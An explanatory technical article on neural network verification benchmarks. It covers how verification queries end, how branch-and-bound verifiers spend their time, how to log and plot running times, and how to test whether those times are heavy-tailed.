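# Heavy-tailed runtimes and timeouts in neural network verification benchmarks

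## What a verification query is and how it can end

In neural network verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing can find failures but cannot rule them out, because the region holds too many inputs to try them all. A verifier answers many questions within seconds, but on others it runs until someone stops it, and it is hard to predict which those will be.

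### The query

The standard example concerns robustness. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph reaches the network as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colour values each). Suppose a network correctly labels one of them "frog". The property to prove is that the label stays "frog" whatever anyone does to the picture, provided that no colour value moves by more than a fixed perturbation radius, ε. A radius of 2/255 lets every value shift by two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which a person would hardly notice. In symbols, with x₀ for the original picture and f_c(x) for the score that the network gives class c, the property is

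f_frog(x) − f_c(x) > 0 for every other class c, and for every x whose values all lie within ε of those of x₀.

Local robustness of this kind is the most studied property, according to *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025). Other properties concern controllers. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) mentions an aircraft collision-avoidance network whose output must stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

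A verification query consists of a network, a property and a timeout. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives the same definition for the "instances" used in the field's annual competition. A benchmark is a set of related queries. The timeout is part of the definition because the same verifier may fail on a given network and property with a limit of 100 seconds but succeed with 1,000.

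### Proved, refuted or unsolved

A query can end in three ways. The verifier may prove the property, showing that no picture within the radius changes the label. It may refute the property by producing a counterexample, which is a picture within the radius that the network labels "cat". The query may also end unsolved, because time or memory ran out or because the verifier returned "unknown". In that case the property is still either true or false, but the verifier has not determined which.

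Verifiers use different names for these endings. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows the verifier α,β-CROWN returning "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Competition results use "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a refutation, because the input file describes a counterexample and "unsat" means that no input satisfies that description.

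A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a proof. One runs the network on the counterexample and looks at the label, though rounding can change the result for an input right on the decision boundary. A proof depends on a long computation inside the verifier. Ladner and colleagues list having solvers write out their proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

People who train robust classifiers usually want a single figure for the whole network. They commonly use verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within the time limit. An unsolved query lowers this figure as much as a refuted one.

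### Attack, bound, then search

A complete verifier always proves or refutes the property if it has enough time and memory, whereas an incomplete verifier may do neither, however long it runs. A complete verifier typically starts with two quick incomplete methods and searches exhaustively only if both fail.

The program begins with an attack, which is a search for a counterexample. It starts at or near the original picture and works out which small changes would most raise the score of a wrong class. It takes a step in that direction, moves any colour value that has left the permitted range back into it, and repeats. If the label changes, the query ends as refuted. A failed attack doesn't settle the query, because it may have missed a counterexample.

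Next the program tries to prove the property using bounds that take little compute. It works through the network layer by layer to compute limits on each neuron's value, then uses these to compute a guaranteed minimum for the frog class's lead over each rival class. If every minimum is above zero, the program has proved the property.

The ReLU, the most common activation function in verification benchmarks, makes many of these bounds imprecise. It passes a positive input on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a neuron's input stays positive or stays negative over the whole region, the ReLU behaves as a straight line there, and the program can represent it exactly. An unstable neuron is one whose input can be negative or positive within the region. Its graph has a kink, which the program replaces with straight lines above and below, losing some precision each time. The computed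 minimum can therefore fall below zero while the true minimum lies above it. When that happens, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN*, the bound neither proves nor disproves the property.

The program then runs branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two subproblems, one for each sign of the neuron's input. Within each subproblem that neuron is a straight line, so the program no longer has to approximate it and the bound can tighten. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the property holds once the bounds prove it in every subproblem, and fails as soon as one subproblem yields a counterexample. The program splits any undecided subproblem again, on another neuron. A subproblem with no unstable neurons left is a linear programming problem (finding the extreme value of a linear formula under linear conditions), which standard solvers answer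 exactly. Kaulen and colleagues give this as the reason the method is complete for ReLU networks.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks in the competition, which have five. It is inefficient for inputs with many dimensions, as Ferrari, Mueller and colleagues (2022) note in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. A photograph, for example, has thousands of dimensions.

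### A network small enough to do by hand

Duong and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. There are two hidden ReLU neurons, x₃ and x₄, and one output, x₅:

x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)

x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

The property is that x₅ never rises above 0. An attack on this network will find no counterexample, because the highest possible output is −0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. But a failed attack does not prove that −0.5 is the maximum.

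The quick bound treats the range of each neuron separately. The input to x₃ runs from −0.5 to 2.5 and the input to x₄ from −4 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. The smallest possible x₃ is 0 and the largest possible x₄ is 2, which gives x₅ ≤ −0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The proof needs an upper bound of 0 or less. This bound is too loose because it pairs the smallest x₃ with the largest x₄, and no single input produces both.

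The program now splits on x₄. If x₄ is inactive, it equals 0, and x₅ = −x₃ − 1. Since x₃ cannot be negative, x₅ is at most −1, so the program can close this case without determining whether x₃ is active.

If x₄ is active, then x₁ + x₂ > 1. Ranges alone now give x₅ ≤ 0.5, which is still too high. But because x₂ exceeds 1 − x₁, the input to x₃ exceeds 1.5 − x₁, which is never less than 0.5. So x₃ must also be active, no unstable neuron remains, and the output is x₅ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3. Its largest value over the permitted inputs is −0.5, which proves this case too. The verifier therefore finishes the proof after one split, with two subproblems instead of the four combinations of neuron states.

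The program closed the active case only because it carried the condition on x₄ across to x₃. Fast bounding methods could not do this until Wang and colleagues built such conditions into a bound that still runs quickly on a graphics processor (GPU).

A sharper bound would have made the split unnecessary. The same paper describes bounds in which the verifier can choose any slope from 0 to 1 for the line below an unstable neuron. If the verifier uses a line of slope 2/3 below x₃, and above x₄ the line that joins the two ends of its graph, (x₁ + x₂ + 3)/3, the terms in x₂ cancel and leave x₅ ≤ (2/3)x₁ − 2/3, which is never above 0. So whether a query needs a search can depend on the bound.

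### Five verifiers

Programmers can implement the attack, bound and split steps in quite different ways. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, computes linear bounds for many subproblems at once on a GPU. It won the competition in 2026 and, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, in 2025. Oval uses much the same bounds, also in batches on a GPU, and adds solvers for a tighter approximation of the ReLU. VeriNet spreads its subproblems over CPUs and passes its bounds to a linear programming solver. When the solver returns a possible counterexample, VeriNet searches nearby to check whether it is genuine.

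Marabou and NeuralSAT instead follow the tradition of programs that decide logical formulas. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) contrast Marabou, which runs on CPUs and reasons about logical and arithmetic constraints together, with the GPU-based α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT adds learned clauses, which record combinations of neuron states that the search has shown to be impossible. It placed second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

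### Where the time goes

The attack and the linear bound usually take seconds because their work does not grow with the difficulty of the query. An attack makes a limited number of passes through the network. Computing a linear bound takes polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, and a GPU does most of it in parallel.

Branch and bound can take far longer in the worst case. Each unstable neuron is either active or inactive, so n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the tree of splits can be at most n levels deep. If no subproblem closes, each level of splitting doubles the number that are open. Ten levels make 1,024 subproblems, twenty make about a million and thirty about a billion. On parallel hardware, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems simultaneously, according to Li and colleagues, which covers a full tree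 of roughly fifteen levels. Beyond that, each further level of full doubling also doubles the running time. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for NP-complete problems can need exponential time in the worst case.

Most queries are much easier than the worst case. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, runs only an attack and a quickly computed bound, without branching. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. Most of the difference is in proofs, of which SuperSimple found 544 and α,β-CROWN found 1,982. The counterexample counts were closer, at 1,007 and 1,182. Most counterexamples seem easy to find, although two thirds of SuperSimple's came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers.

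The number of proofs varies much more from one benchmark to another. On networks that classify malware, SuperSimple produced 120 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 121. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in a hundred classes, SuperSimple produced none and α,β-CROWN produced 127. Hardware may explain some of that difference, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

Queries that the verifier fails to solve can take up nearly all of the computing time. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 500 queries about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 251, and the whole set took 41.86 hours on a GPU. If the other 249 all ran to the limit, they used 41.5 of those hours, which leaves an average of about five seconds for each solved query.

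## Recording the running times of a benchmark

The figure of five seconds for a solved vision transformer query comes from two totals and an assumption about the unsolved runs. Authors often publish only totals, which show roughly where the computing time went. Very different sets of running times can add up to the same total, so readers need a record of every run to see the individual times.

### What to log

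The record should have one line per run, with these entries:

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Proved, refuted or unsolved, plus the counterexample if there is one |
| Wall-clock time | Seconds from launching the verifier until it exits |
| Time limit | The limit for this query, and the kind of time it counts |
| Reason for stopping | Answer, time limit, memory failure, "unknown" or crash |
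| Hardware | Processor, number of cores, GPU and memory available to the run |
| Seed | The number that fixes the verifier's random choices |
| Start-up overhead | Seconds the verifier needs for a trivial network |

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock, while processor time is the total time that all the cores spend working. In their study of early termination, Kaulen and colleagues limited each run to 600 seconds of wall-clock time and gave it 28 cores and a GPU. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, allowed 900 seconds of processor time on four cores. A program that keeps all four cores busy reaches that limit after 225 seconds of wall-clock time, so the 900-second limit may be stricter than the 600-second one.

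The reason a run stopped is easy to leave out of the log, but without it readers can't tell whether a longer time limit might help. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 queries about neural networks written in C. UAutomizer hit the time limit on 754 of them. 2LS returned "unknown" on 894, in some cases because a built-in check rejects mathematical functions that it does not support. CBMC had no recorded timeouts, but its 340 errors may include some, because it exits with an error code when its time runs out. If the log contained only the word "unsolved", these three programs would look much alike. A longer limit might help UAutomizer, but it would not help 2LS with the queries that its check rejects.

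Six seconds of start-up overhead hardly change a ten-minute run, but they can make up nine tenths of a short one. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2025 competition ran every verifier on tiny networks and took its shortest time as its overhead. The overhead was 0.9 seconds for nnenum, which runs on CPUs and computes the set of outputs a network can reach. It was 6.0 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 14.2 seconds for NNV, which also computes reachable sets.

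The same organisers found that rounding made some counterexamples valid on one machine but not on another, which is a good reason to record the counterexample and the hardware used along with the verdict.

The competition report lists one time for each verifier on each query. These times show how running times differ between queries, but not how much the time on a single query would change with another seed. Measuring that requires running the verifier on the same query many times with different seeds and logging each seed.

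### Cactus plots and survival plots

A cactus plot of the logged running times shows the number of queries solved, N(t), against the time t allowed for each query. The curve rises by one at the running time of each solved query. Many authors put the count on the horizontal axis instead, so it is worth checking the labels.

A survival plot shows the share of runs still unfinished after time t. With n queries in all,

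P(T > t) = 1 − N(t)/n.

Suppose a verifier has 100 seconds for each of ten queries and solves seven, in 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 40 seconds. The cactus curve climbs to six solved queries by 5 seconds, stays flat until 40 seconds, and then rises to seven. The survival curve falls to 0.4 by 5 seconds and to 0.3 at 40 seconds, then stays there until the 100-second limit. The other three running times are censored, meaning we know only that they exceed 100 seconds, so neither curve should continue past that limit.

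The cactus plot suits someone who wants to know how many queries are solved within a given time limit. It does not show the unsolved queries unless the author draws a line at the total number of queries. The survival plot shows them as the height at which the curve ends. Both plots need a logarithmic time axis, since the times can range from a fraction of a second to ten minutes. A logarithmic vertical axis also helps on the survival plot because it stretches out the last few per cent of runs, where any heavy tail would be.

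If a verifier runs out of memory after three seconds and stops without an answer, three seconds is not its solving time, and how to record the run depends on the purpose. If the plot is to show what the verifier solves on this machine, the query counts as unsolved up to the time limit. If the aim is to estimate how long the search would have taken with more memory, the run is censored at three seconds, because we know only that the search would have taken longer than that.

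Plots that pool several benchmarks can mislead when the time limits differ. The competition caps the sum of the limits at six hours per benchmark, so a benchmark with many queries must have a shorter limit for each. The limit is 20 seconds for each of the 1,080 queries in safeNLP, a sentence classification benchmark, and 116 seconds for each of the 186 queries in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved all the safeNLP queries, which make up 42% of everything it solved in the main track. Its curve on a pooled cactus plot must flatten after about 20 seconds, because no queries remain from safeNLP, the largest benchmark.

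Separate curves for proofs and counterexamples are useful, but an unsolved query could belong to either. If another verifier has solved the query, its result shows which curve the query belongs to. Otherwise, one can plot only the solved queries of each kind and should note this in the label.

### What can be recovered from totals

Kaulen and colleagues ran three verifiers on eleven benchmarks and published the number of solved queries and the total time for each verifier on each benchmark. The last two columns below extend the vision transformer estimate to all of α,β-CROWN's results, again assuming that every unsolved run lasted the full 600 seconds.

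| Benchmark | Queries | Solved | GPU hours | Time on unsolved queries | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x100 | 960 | 868 | 31.44 | 49% | 67 |
| 8x100 | 947 | 767 | 41.32 | 73% | 53 |
| Conv Big | 929 | 918 | 1.50 | impossible | impossible |
| Conv Small | 980 | 979 | 1.26 | 13% | 4 |
| ResNet 2B | 703 | 619 | 15.16 | 92% | 7 |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 | 51.73 | 99% | 11 |
| Oval21 | 500 | 210 | 50.47 | 96% | 37 |
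| ViT | 500 | 251 | 41.86 | 99% | 5 |
| SRI ResNet A | 500 | 198 | 51.74 | 97% | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 24.73 | 94% | 16 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 421 | 14.63 | 90% | 13 |

The networks in the first four rows classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and the others classify photographs. Marabou and Oval21 refer to benchmarks here, though verifiers share those names. Over the whole table, α,β-CROWN left 1,734 of 7,519 queries (23%) unsolved, and these took nearly 90% of the 326 hours.

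The assumption that every unsolved run lasts the full 600 seconds fails for Conv Big. Its 11 unsolved runs would then have taken 1.83 hours, but the entire benchmark took only 1.50 hours. Even if the 918 solved queries had taken no time, the unsolved runs would have averaged at most 491 seconds. Some of them therefore ended early, perhaps because memory ran out or the verifier returned "unknown". Identifying the cause would require a log of why each run stopped, in addition to the totals.

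A much smaller error would also matter on ViT, the vision transformer benchmark. If each of its 249 unsolved runs had stopped 1% early, after 594 seconds, the average for a solved query would rise from 5 seconds to 11. The same error on 5x100 would change the average by less than a second, because unsolved runs account for only half of the time there. So the ViT figure is good evidence that the solved queries were quick on average, but the exact average is unreliable.

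Even a correct average is a poor guide to how long a typical query takes. The average on 5x100 would be 67 seconds if all 868 solved queries took about a minute, or if 771 took one second and 97 took nearly ten minutes. A cactus plot would distinguish these cases. The average is probably high partly because α,β-CROWN spends up to the first 240 seconds on the two small networks, 5x100 and 8x100, tightening its bounds with mixed integer programming. This slower method represents the state of each unstable neuron exactly, as a variable that is either 0 or 1.

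The average time per solved query can also make a better verifier look slower. By the same calculation, Oval averaged about 20 seconds on 5x100, less than a third of α,β-CROWN's figure. But Oval solved only 430 queries and took 91 hours to run the benchmark, while α,β-CROWN solved 868 in 31 hours. Hard queries count toward a verifier's average only if it solves them, so solving more of them can raise the average.

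Medians avoid some of this if they are taken over all queries. On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved fewer than half of the queries, so we know only that the median exceeds 600 seconds. On ViT, it solved 251 of 500. The median therefore falls between the 250th and 251st shortest times, which are those of the two slowest solved queries. If two more queries had gone unsolved, the median could not have been reported.

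For two benchmarks, Kaulen and colleagues also report how many queries each verifier solved after the first ten seconds. On Conv Big, α,β-CROWN solved 1, Oval 19 and VeriNet 70. On Marabou, each of the three solved between 11 and 15. α,β-CROWN therefore solved at least 178 of its 193 solved Marabou queries within ten seconds, and more than nine tenths of its solved runs took less time than its average of nearly 11 seconds.

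### Times for single queries

The 2025 competition report goes further and lists the raw time for every query. For two benchmarks, the table below gives approximate shares of the queries that each verifier solved, after subtracting its start-up overhead from the times.

| Benchmark and verifier | Answer | Within 1 s | Within 10 s | Within 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nnenum | Counterexample | 98% | 98% | 100% |
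| ACAS Xu, nnenum | Proof | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT | Counterexample | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT | Proof | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT | Counterexample | 0% | over 90% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT | Proof | 0% | under 5% | 100% |

On ACAS Xu both verifiers solved all 186 queries, so these are also shares of the whole benchmark. nnenum found at least 44 of the 47 counterexamples within a second and another after 32 seconds. It completed at least 110 of the 139 proofs within a second, but two took about a minute. α,β-CROWN mostly needed less than three seconds, for both counterexamples and proofs. Without the subtraction, it would have no answers within six seconds.

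Whether a query is slow depends on the verifier. The two proofs that took nnenum a minute took α,β-CROWN a little over two seconds each. NeuralSAT needed between 60 and 108 seconds for five counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN found all five in under a second. Running times also become outdated quickly. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu queries, verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

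Nearly all of NeuralSAT's proofs on ACAS Xu took between 12 and 16 seconds, whether the query was easy or hard for other verifiers, probably because NeuralSAT completes a fixed stage before it can return any proof. On a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, its times repeat almost to the tenth of a second, with about twenty queries at 26.7 seconds before subtraction and others at 12.5 or 18.5. Such clusters appear on a cactus plot as steep jumps, whose position reflects the program's schedule more than the difficulty of the queries.

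NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, nearly all after 75 to 80 seconds. A search that branches more on harder queries would give a wide spread of times. NNV's statistical method, which offers only probabilistic guarantees, may explain the narrow range. When the organisers allowed a small rounding tolerance in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of the 190 proofs as wrong. Unusually regular times are worth investigating before plotting.

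The running times on CIFAR-100 are more worrying than those on ACAS Xu. NeuralSAT correctly solved 112 of 200 CIFAR-100 queries. It found most of its 25 counterexamples about three seconds after start-up, but its 87 proofs took up to 96 seconds. Roughly three quarters of its answers took more than ten seconds. With a ten-second limit, NeuralSAT would have kept nearly all of its counterexamples but lost nearly all of its proofs, and the network would have looked far less robust.

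In CORA, a benchmark of small image classifiers named after the verifier whose team proposed it, the running times split into two groups with almost nothing between them. α,β-CROWN answered 40 of the first 60 queries, with 21 counterexamples and 19 proofs, each in about a second or less after start-up. No verifier in the competition solved the other 20. A survival plot of these runs would drop to a third almost immediately and then stay flat until the time limit. The flat part alone cannot show whether the remaining queries needed twice the time limit or a thousand times as long.

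### When the correct answers come late

Manino and colleagues found a contrary pattern in their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0. It contains C code for single activation functions, layers and whole networks, and its designers established the correct verdict in advance for most of the properties. Averaged over the eight program verifiers, 11% of verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. The correct verdicts were spread fairly evenly over the 900-second time limit, while almost all of the wrong ones came in the first few seconds. Almost a third of the inconclusive runs also ended in the first few seconds, and more than half ended near the limit.

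Here a survival curve that counted every run that ended, whatever its verdict, would fall steeply at the start and make the verifiers look fast, but most of that drop would come from refusals and wrong answers. Only correct verdicts should lower the curve, which is another reason to log the verdict separately from why the run stopped.

The comparison with neural network verifiers has limits. The eight programs here check the exact rounding of every operation, and they lack the fast linear bounds that settle many queries for α,β-CROWN. The distribution also pools results from all eight programs and nine kinds of code, and a mixture of different curves can look even. Still, the comparison is enough to show that quick correct answers depend on having a fast method that works on many of the queries, and are not a general feature of verification.

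### Do most queries finish in seconds?

Whether most queries are solved within ten seconds depends partly on whether one counts all queries or only the solved ones. On Conv Big, α,β-CROWN solved 917 of all 929 queries within ten seconds. On the Marabou benchmark, more than nine tenths of the solved queries took at most ten seconds, but these were only about 36% of all queries. For NeuralSAT on CIFAR-100, not even most of the solved queries finished that quickly.

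The share of queries a verifier solves also depends on how the queries were chosen. For the first five benchmarks in the α,β-CROWN table, Kaulen and colleagues took the first 1,000 test images and kept those that the network classified correctly. α,β-CROWN solved 92% of these queries. For the other six benchmarks, they followed the selection rules of earlier competitions, and where a benchmark offered several networks or radii, they picked those with the most timeouts. α,β-CROWN solved 54% of these queries. The ViT, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks already excluded queries that an attack or a simple bound could settle, and the radius for each Oval21 query came from a search for one at which both would fail.

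That filtering makes the ViT result more surprising, because α,β-CROWN was still quick on the half it solved. Removing the easiest queries can leave some that a tighter bound or a short search solves within seconds, and others that are still unsolved at a time limit a hundred times longer.

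## Testing whether the running times are heavy-tailed

A survival curve like the one for CORA is not enough to show that running times are heavy-tailed, even though it looks that way, because the tail that matters lies mostly beyond the time limit and the curve mixes many different queries. A proper test needs a definition of the tail, repeated runs of the same query, and a way to include the runs that did not finish.

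### Exponential, log-normal and power-law tails

Heavy tails are usually defined by comparison with the exponential distribution, P(T > t) = e^(−λt). If running times follow it, a run that has lasted an hour is as likely to finish in the next second as one that has just begun, and very long runs are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function, P(T > t), falls more slowly than any exponential. *Bayes DistNet* (2020), which predicts the running times of randomized algorithms, uses the term in this sense.

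In a power-law tail, P(T > t) is close to C·t^(−α) for large t. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if α exceeds 1, and the variance only if α exceeds 2.

Running times are log-normal if their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal tail also falls more slowly than any exponential, but it eventually falls faster than any power of t, so the distribution's mean and variance are finite. Not everyone calls this tail heavy. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) reserves the term for power laws with an index below 2. The paper studies solvers for logic and scheduling problems that search by backtracking, which means undoing earlier choices that turn out not to work.

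Suppose that P(T > t) = t^(−1/2) for t of at least 1 second. Half of the runs finish within 4 seconds, but 10% pass 100 seconds and 1% pass 10,000 seconds, which is nearly three hours. To find the mean with a time limit L, count each unfinished run as L seconds. The result is the area under the survival curve up to L:

1 + ∫₁ᴸ t^(−1/2) dt = 2√L − 1.

This mean is 19 seconds at L = 100, 199 seconds at L = 10,000 and 1,999 seconds at L = 1,000,000. It keeps growing as L increases, so an average running time for such a query would mostly reflect the time limit.

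Gomes and colleagues give a simple example of a process with this index, a random walk that moves one step left or right at each toss of a coin. The time it takes to return to its starting point has a tail index of exactly 1/2. In their 10,000 simulated walks, half returned within two steps, but about 1% took more than 5,000.

The table compares the t^(−1/2) power law with two alternatives. All three curves agree at 10 seconds, and the log-normal also agrees with the power law at 600 seconds.

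| Unfinished after | Power law, α = 1/2 | Log-normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 31.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| 100 s | 10.0% | 11.7% | 0.001% |
| 600 s | 4.1% | 4.1% | practically none |
| 10,000 s | 1.0% | 0.45% | practically none |
| 1,000,000 s | 0.1% | 0.003% | practically none |
| Mean time | infinite | about 400 s | about 9 s |

A few hundred runs would easily be enough to rule out an exponential distribution. A log-normal is much harder to distinguish from a power law, because the two differ greatly only at running times longer than benchmarks reach.

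### Spread across queries and spread across runs

Running a verifier once on each query of a benchmark gives the distribution of running times across queries. Running it many times on one query, with a new seed each time, gives the distribution of running times for that query. Either distribution can have a heavy tail even if the other does not.

A pooled survival curve can look very heavy-tailed even when no single query's running time varies, in which case a new seed would never help. If half of a benchmark's queries always take 1 second and the other half always take a million, the curve drops to 50% after one second and stays there for eleven days. A smoother mixture can even follow a power law. If half of the queries always take 4 seconds, a quarter 16 seconds, an eighth 64 seconds and so on, the share unfinished after 4ᵏ seconds is 2⁻ᵏ, which is the t^(−1/2) curve again.

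The results on the Marabou benchmark look more like the two-group mixture. α,β-CROWN had at most 322 of the 500 queries unsolved after 10 seconds and 307 after 600. A power law through those two points would have an index of about 0.012, so the time limit would have to grow by a factor of roughly 10²⁵ to halve the number of unsolved queries. The benchmark seems more likely to contain one group of easy queries and another whose running times exceed the limit by an unknown amount.

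A slow query may also be slow only for one way of searching. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each. Of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of five CPU verifiers, but only 42 were solved by all five. Even with a single solver, Gomes and colleagues found that some problems that seemed exceptionally hard became easy on some runs once they added a little randomness to the search, a difference that one run per query cannot reveal.

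This test has to vary the verifier's own seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) is about training seeds, and changing a training seed produces a different network and therefore a different query.

### Repeating one query

The verifier must make random choices during the search itself, because if the seed affects only the attack, repeated runs measure only variation in the attack. Gomes and colleagues had their solvers choose at random among options that each solver's scoring rule ranked equally. Where ties were rare, they also treated every option within a set percentage of the best score as tied. A verifier could use the same method to choose which neuron to split next. It would remain complete, because it would still have to close every subproblem.

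The next step is to plot the logarithm of the share unfinished against the logarithm of time. For a power law,

log P(T > t) = log C − α log t,

so the tail is a straight line with slope −α. An exponential tail bends sharply downwards and a log-normal tail bends gently.

Gomes and colleagues ran a solver 10,000 times on one school timetabling problem. They counted backtracks instead of seconds so that the result wouldn't depend on the machine. About 20% of the runs were unfinished after a thousand backtracks and 5% after a million. The unfinished share fell by a factor of 4 while the number of backtracks grew by a factor of 1,000, which gives a tail index of log 4 / log 1,000, or 0.20. Their fitted index was 0.219.

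The eight fitted indices ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, all low enough to imply an infinite mean. On one logistics planning problem, the index was 0.36 for a solver called Satz and 0.67 for Relsat, which also learns from failed branches. The index therefore depends on both the solver and the problem.

All eight came from problems that have a solution. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on unsolvable problems, where the solver must rule out every possibility. In neural network verification, a solution is a counterexample, and a problem is unsolvable when the property holds. Their results are therefore a better precedent for slow counterexample searches than for slow proofs, and one should fit the running times of the two kinds of query separately.

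### Counting the unfinished runs

A censored run still carries information, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator uses it without assuming any particular curve. At each time tᵢ when some run finishes, let nᵢ be the number of runs still going just before and dᵢ the number that finish. The estimated survival function is then

P(T > t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all tᵢ up to t.

Suppose ten runs of one query have a limit of 600 seconds. Four finish, at 2, 5, 20 and 200 seconds, one runs out of memory at 50 seconds, and five reach the limit. The estimate falls to 0.7 after 20 seconds. Six runs are still going just before 200 seconds, and one finishes then, so the estimate falls to 0.7 × 5/6, or 0.58. Leaving out the failed run would give 0.56.

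If every unfinished run stops at the same limit, the estimator gives the ordinary survival plot. The estimator is useful when runs stop early for other reasons, but it assumes that the stopped runs had about as long left as the runs that continued. Memory failures probably break this assumption, since the largest searches run out of memory first. The true curve would then be higher than the estimate. The quick refusals that Manino and colleagues recorded are not censored searches, since more time would not help.

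To estimate a tail index, choose a time m at which the tail begins and ignore runs that finish sooner. Under a power law, the chance that one of the remaining runs lasts beyond t is (t/m)^(−α). Each run that finishes at tᵢ contributes the probability density at tᵢ to the likelihood, and each run stopped at cⱼ contributes the probability of lasting beyond cⱼ. If r runs finish in the tail, the likelihood is greatest at

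α̂ = r / (Σ ln(tᵢ/m) + Σ ln(cⱼ/m)).

The standard error of α̂ is roughly α̂/√r. With no censored runs, α̂ is the Hill estimator, the standard estimate of a tail index. Gomes and colleagues derived nearly the same formula for runs with a common time limit, but used the running time of the longest finished run in place of the limit. They treated roughly the slowest 30% of runs as the tail.

Leaving out the runs that timed out, or treating them as if they had finished at the limit, makes the tail look lighter than it is. In the t^(−1/2) example with m = 10 seconds and a limit of 600 seconds, the true index is 0.5. Leaving those runs out gives an estimate of about 0.72 on average, and treating them as finished gives about 0.57.

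A good power-law fit means little until it has been compared with a log-normal fit to the same runs, with timeouts treated the same way. The comparison should allow for the log-normal's extra parameter. Repeating the power-law fit with a later starting time m also helps, because the index should stay about the same if the power law is right but rise if the running times are log-normal. For the log-normal in the table, the slope is 0.43 between 10 and 100 seconds, 0.59 between 100 and 600, and 1.1 between 10,000 and a million.

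The log-normal distribution is a serious candidate. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) reports that earlier researchers found it fitted the running times of two solvers, Sparrow and CCASAT, on randomly generated logic problems. Those solvers repeatedly adjust a trial solution, so the result may not carry over to branch and bound, which searches a tree.

### Why 600 seconds is too short

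The range from 1 second to 600 seconds covers 2.8 decades (factors of ten). α,β-CROWN takes about six seconds to start up, so its range covers only two decades. Gomes and colleagues followed their runs to a million backtracks, a range of six decades, and usually had 10,000 runs of each problem.

Between 10 and 600 seconds, the power law and log-normal in the table never differ by more than about 2.5 percentage points. With a hundred runs, chance typically moves an observed share of 20% by about 4 points. About 28 of the hundred runs would finish in that window, so the estimated index would have a standard error of 0.09 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. That would be good evidence of a slope below 1 within the window, but not of what happens after 600 seconds.

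One could continue the runs that are unfinished at 600 seconds until 10,000 seconds. By then, 24% of them would still be running under the power law and 11% under the log-normal. Distinguishing the two distributions for a single query takes about a hundred such runs, and getting that many requires starting about 2,500. Continuing those hundred runs would add about a hundred hours of computing under the power law.

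Even with unlimited time, the power law could not continue forever, because n unstable neurons have at most 2ⁿ combinations of states and the longest possible run is therefore finite. At 1,000 subproblems a second, a verifier would check 2¹⁵ combinations in 33 seconds, which is too short a range for a long tail. It would need twelve days to check 2³⁰, and a power law could then hold from one second to about a million seconds.

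Gomes and colleagues accept this point and describe their own tails as truncated. They argue that a power law is still a good description, because it holds over several orders of magnitude and solvers rarely reach the upper bound on hard problems. The mean is then finite but still useless in practice. If the t^(−1/2) curve stopped at a million seconds, its mean would be about 2,000 seconds, while half the runs would finish within 4 seconds. The bound also bends the end of the curve downwards, which can make a truncated power law look log-normal.

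### Repeated runs of neural network verifiers

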